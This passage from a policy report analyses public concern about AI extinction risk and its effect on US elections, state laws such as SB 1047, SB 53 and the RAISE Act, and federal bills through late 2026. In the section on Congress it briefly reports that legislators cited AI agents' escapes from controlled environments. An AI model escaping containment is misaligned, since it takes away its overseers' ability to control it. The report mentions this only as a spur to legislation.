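The result on testing is less secure than the one on society, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, but the same question about society. They compared these 97 people's answers before and after, without subtracting the change in other groups. If the second set of testing questions drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read.

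Trippenbach and colleagues tested warnings about AI on 1,063 respondents to find out which would make people act. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that extinction messages do poorly because people push away thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a disaster that has never happened.

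However, a message that gets people to act may not lead them to address competition between AI developers. A worried parent may want age limits on chatbots, and a worried worker may want better unemployment benefits. A frontier developer could accept both measures and train its next model just as fast. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such concerns will make people pay more attention to AI and demand broader rules, but their test doesn't show that the concerns lead to that demand.

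None of these experiments shows how long the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues, measured opinions in the same session as the reading. Experiments with political advertising have often found that most of the effect fades within weeks. Repeated news coverage might sustain the effect, but in ordinary life people also hear opposing arguments.

### The letters, the book and the film

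In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had registered xAI earlier that month. No major lab announced a pause in response. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

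The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But many people also first tried ChatGPT or heard about it in those months, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. The figure was still 52% in June 2026, after three more years of warnings.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the two appeals. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when a California couple sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide. Searches measure curiosity better than concern, but this pattern fits the finding that people respond more to harm they can imagine happening to their own family.

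The 2023 appeals may have influenced governments more than the public. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI in the months before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit that November.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. This shows that the cause can unite people who agree on little else, but it is weaker evidence of what the public as a whole thinks, because the signatories are self-selected.

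A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. In it, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience when Soares spoke about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares talked for 13 minutes, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him before the audience asked questions.

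| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate of the risk | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their minds most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them.

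The results are weak evidence about the general public, because people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusually interested in the subject. Only about half of the audience completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker, Soares, was one of the two researchers.

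*The AI Doc*, which opened in American cinemas in late March 2026, follows the filmmaker Daniel Roher, an expectant father, as he questions critics of AI and the heads of the leading companies. There is no good evidence of how it affected its viewers, but any national effect was too small to see in Quinnipiac's polls. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% just before the film opened and 53% in September. Between the two polls, people also heard about the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' calls to slow down, which may have changed what they wanted the government to do but didn't noticeably change this judgment.

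### Whether alarm misleads people or advertises AI

Critics argue that these appeals give the public a false picture. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be to be safely ignored. That is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't justify telling people that disaster is likely.

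The Harvard survey shows how hard it is to decide who has been misled. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16%. The Harvard audience's estimates were far above both figures before the talk and even higher after it. If the researchers were right, the talk misinformed people. But the researchers answered before three years of rapid progress, and their question didn't include the assumption that companies would face few restrictions. Researchers who build AI may also be reluctant to think that their work is dangerous. An appeal could reduce the problem by including the wide range of expert estimates.

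Another objection is that warnings about AI advertise it, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that such warnings probably did not cause the surge in investment. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the resulting speed of development made people more afraid.

That seems right for the period since 2022, but the objection is stronger for earlier years. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic. Still, warnings can speed up a race if they reach a few ambitious founders and investors, even if reaching voters would slow it down.

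### Whether people feel powerless and know that others are worried

Alarm can also leave people feeling helpless, as *The Day After* seems to have done. Hou and colleagues' readers became less confident, and someone who no longer believes that tests can make AI safe may support a halt or may decide that nothing will help.

There is little direct evidence on whether people think the course of AI is inevitable. The closest is from Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, in which 66% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 76% said people just needed to keep up with it, so at least 42% agreed with both statements. These people may be resigned, or they may just be practical, since a person can want stricter laws and still learn to use AI in the meantime. It would be better to ask people whether they think governments could slow AI development if they tried.

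Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, was closer to the fatalism Harris describes. He expects self-driving trucks to take his job, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Harris's hope also depends on common knowledge, which requires people to know that others share their concern. No published poll seems to have asked Americans how many other Americans think AI is moving too fast. The 69% who had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown knew that some powerful people were worried, but we don't know what they believed about the views of the general public.

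People can badly misjudge what others think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found in 2022 that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that people estimated this support at only about 40%. If Americans also underestimate support for slowing AI, news that most of them want a slowdown could encourage people who thought they were alone, but repeating it will achieve little if they already know.

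Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether common knowledge makes citizens more active. They could ask a few thousand people to guess what share of the public thinks AI is developing too fast, tell a randomly chosen half that the answer is 64%, and compare how many in each half write to a member of Congress over the following month. The experiment wouldn't show whether common knowledge makes developers hold back, because developers can't learn from a poll of the public what their rivals will do.

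## Public concern about AI in elections and legislation

Public concern changes a developer's incentives only if politicians believe that votes depend on it, write a rule that applies to developers, and get that rule past everyone who can block it. In the United States, concern about AI has so far been more effective at blocking things, such as data centers and a ban on state AI laws, than at limiting the race to develop AI. By early December 2026 Congress had put no limits on frontier development, and the laws in California and New York mostly required developers to disclose what they were doing.

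### How a majority can lose

Suppose a weak safety rule costs each of 200 million adults $10 a year and saves each of five companies $200 million. The public loses $2 billion and the companies gain $1 billion, so the country would be better off with a stronger rule. But hardly anyone will spend an evening lobbying Congress to save $10, while each company could spend $50 million on lobbying and still gain $150 million. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little to lose.

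Voting takes less effort than lobbying, so elections can correct some of this. But voters have to judge each candidate on many issues at once, so a candidate can win despite opposing a popular policy, as Reagan did in 1984 when he opposed the nuclear freeze.

A visible disaster can help legislation pass by making many people care about an issue at the same time. In the early 1960s, drug companies had weakened a bill to regulate them more strictly. Then Americans learned in 1962 that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and Congress passed a stronger version of the bill within months. One of its main requirements was that companies prove their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

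The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of AI rules a similar opportunity. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties cited AI agents' escapes from controlled environments when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That month, though, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that the House was about to vote on protecting residents from data center costs and that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

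### California and New York

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and the Hollywood actors' union supported it, and after some amendments Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

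Poll results on SB 1047 depended heavily on who paid for the poll. One for the Center for AI Safety, which supported the bill, found that 77% of Californians wanted companies to test models for safety risks. In another for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, respondents heard that startups might face tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 28% supported the bill while 46% opposed it. The legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it targeted the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

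A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require audits or ban the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it, and other companies opposed it less strongly than SB 1047. Public opinion probably does not explain the different result, since the public had no obvious reason to prefer the weaker bill. The lighter requirements for developers are a better explanation.

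New York's RAISE Act met similar opposition but was not vetoed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Supporters cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers favored it, while technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. She signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

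| | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation |
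| RAISE Act, amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

If a model took $1 billion of computing to train, a first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. A company that expects to earn billions by releasing first won't hold back for fear of losing $1 million. The surviving laws may help more in an assurance game, because they let each developer see what its rivals have promised and give regulators some way to check.

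### The fight over state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Large technology companies and investors argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American developers and help China. Opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians. In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed preemption, had found that about three Americans opposed it for every one in favor.

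The final result matched public opinion here, but the public had well-organized allies. Governors and attorneys general stood to lose some of their own powers and had the staff to defend them. They also only had to stop a bill, which is much easier than passing one.

President Trump then issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and told other agencies to consider withholding federal money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors of both parties objected, and Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said an executive order couldn't block a state's laws. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up a task force, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws and several other steps had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built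 in Real Time*. The state laws stayed in force, although some legislatures may have dropped bills because they feared losing federal money.

A third attempt, the draft Great American AI Act, would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers in return for a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft in June 2026. Two technology trade groups supported it, while the main federation of American unions opposed it, and House Democrats' AI commission said it couldn't serve as a basis for talks. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This shows support for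 more regulation, but not for any particular division of power between the federal government and the states.

### Money in the midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, gets much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political action committee, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The fight was therefore partly between people and companies with a stake in AI, and the size of Public First's budget doesn't measure how worried the public is.

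The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were decided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |
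| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were in safe seats. The primary of Alex Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, was a more direct contest. He lost in June even though Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. One race can't show what the money achieved, but a legislator elsewhere might take his loss as a warning.

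His defeat also created problems for the winning side. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Both networks mostly stayed out of close general elections. An analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter thinks the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI was. That may be right, but primaries also have fewer voters, so the same amount of money can have more influence there.

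### What the results say about AI

Democrats won control of both chambers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other reports describe the question as also covering AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but they ranked below the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

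These answers don't show that AI decided the election. Suppose 56 of 100 voters call data centers a crucial or major factor, but 52 of those 56 would have chosen the same candidate anyway. The issue then changed at most four votes, and some of those changes may have canceled out. Voters could also call several issues major. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes national conditions as strongly unfavorable to Republicans.

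Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their communities. Among these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This makes it plausible that opposition to data centers affected votes, but some people may have turned against data centers because Trump supported them, and the survey took place months before the election.

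Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought, because they were only about data centers. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures in ten states, with voters siding against the industry on all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and voters in places that hold such votes are probably angrier about data centers than average.

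Politicians may respond to the election whether or not AI was the deciding issue, because they have to guess what voters will do next. Scott Wiener is going to Congress, as is Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a group to work on AI safety. It also suggests that states may act faster than Congress, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments.

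### The bills in Congress

The federal bills differ greatly in what they would do to the race and in their chances.

| Bill | Effect on frontier developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Stops construction and expansion of large AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards | Not law; in committee in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development until a new agency has rules | Not law; sponsors still campaigning for it |
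| FRONTIER Act | Requires risk plans, incident reports and outside audits | Not law; Trahan is rewriting it |

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the AI data center moratorium in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. It would cover sites used to develop large AI models and any AI data center above 20 megawatts. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea at first. Democratic Senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand China the lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Support has grown since the midterms. Leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in mid-November, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House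 Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley wants his party to pass one before it loses its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

The superintelligence ban, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Several employees of leading AI companies support the ban. But Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That could include systems far weaker than most people mean by the word, perhaps even some current models. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*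 (2026) reports a narrower definition, AI that exceeds human ability, and a court would need to know which definition applied before imposing a prison sentence.

The FRONTIER Act has the best prospects because it grew out of the draft by Obernolte and Trahan and would require things that some large developers already accept. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Neither version of the bill would stop a developer from accelerating.

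Penalties would matter more if the bill kept those in the June draft, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts at up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a $500 million company and 0.7% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

Companies can still influence the details. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, he objected that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Dario Amodei later proposed a much stricter law, and Anthropic's lobbying on the next bill will help show how committed he is to it.

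Even a united Democratic Party can't pass these bills alone. It will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 that most bills need. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, based on Lau and colleagues' count of 259 Democratic House seats, at least 31 House Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter rules. Trump could change his mind, but supporters of a bill that limits the pace of AI would have to persuade him or a large part of his party.

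### Whether limits on data centers slow the race

A serious objection to relying on public pressure is that most of it is aimed at something other than AI itself. In research described in Talking Points Memo, only 13% of people asked to explain their views on data centers expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, while 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Politicians could satisfy many of these people with quieter cooling fans and cheaper electricity. Hawley has co-sponsored a bill that would make data centers use their own power sources, which wouldn't slow a developer that could find the power.

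Supporters of a moratorium can reply that frontier models need enormous computing power, so limits on data center construction also limit AI, whether or not voters intended that. The Institute for Progress figures used earlier imply that each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months of progress. Texas, whose new governor has promised a moratorium, has about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. A developer that lost a quarter of its computing power and couldn't replace it would fall about six weeks behind. The real delay would probably be shorter, because existing data centers would keep running and companies could build in other states.

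A national moratorium would slow developers more. If computing power would otherwise have doubled twice during the freeze, they would lose about 6.5 months. This rough estimate comes from comparisons between American and Chinese companies, not from an actual freeze. The delay could be shorter if developers put better chips into old buildings or rented computing power abroad, or longer if having less computing power for experiments slowed the discovery of better methods.

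The delay might also come too late. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at the bank OakNorth, told NDTV (2026) that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on schedule through 2028. He assumes that companies can finish those sites. The moratorium bill would stop construction at once, so it could have an effect sooner than the local measures.

The bill could also change the companies' incentives indirectly. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) explains that the freeze would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, along with protections for workers, electricity customers and local communities. A developer that wanted to build again would have a reason to support such a law. Because every American developer would face the same freeze, none would fall behind another by complying, though Chinese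 developers could keep building.

Rules written in a hurry could also protect the largest companies from competition. A construction freeze would let current owners keep their data centers but stop newcomers from building any, and might let the owners charge more for computing power. Audits have a similar effect if they cost about the same for every company. A $5 million audit takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The June draft would have exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, which would protect most startups but do less for a company just above that line that was trying to catch up with the leaders.
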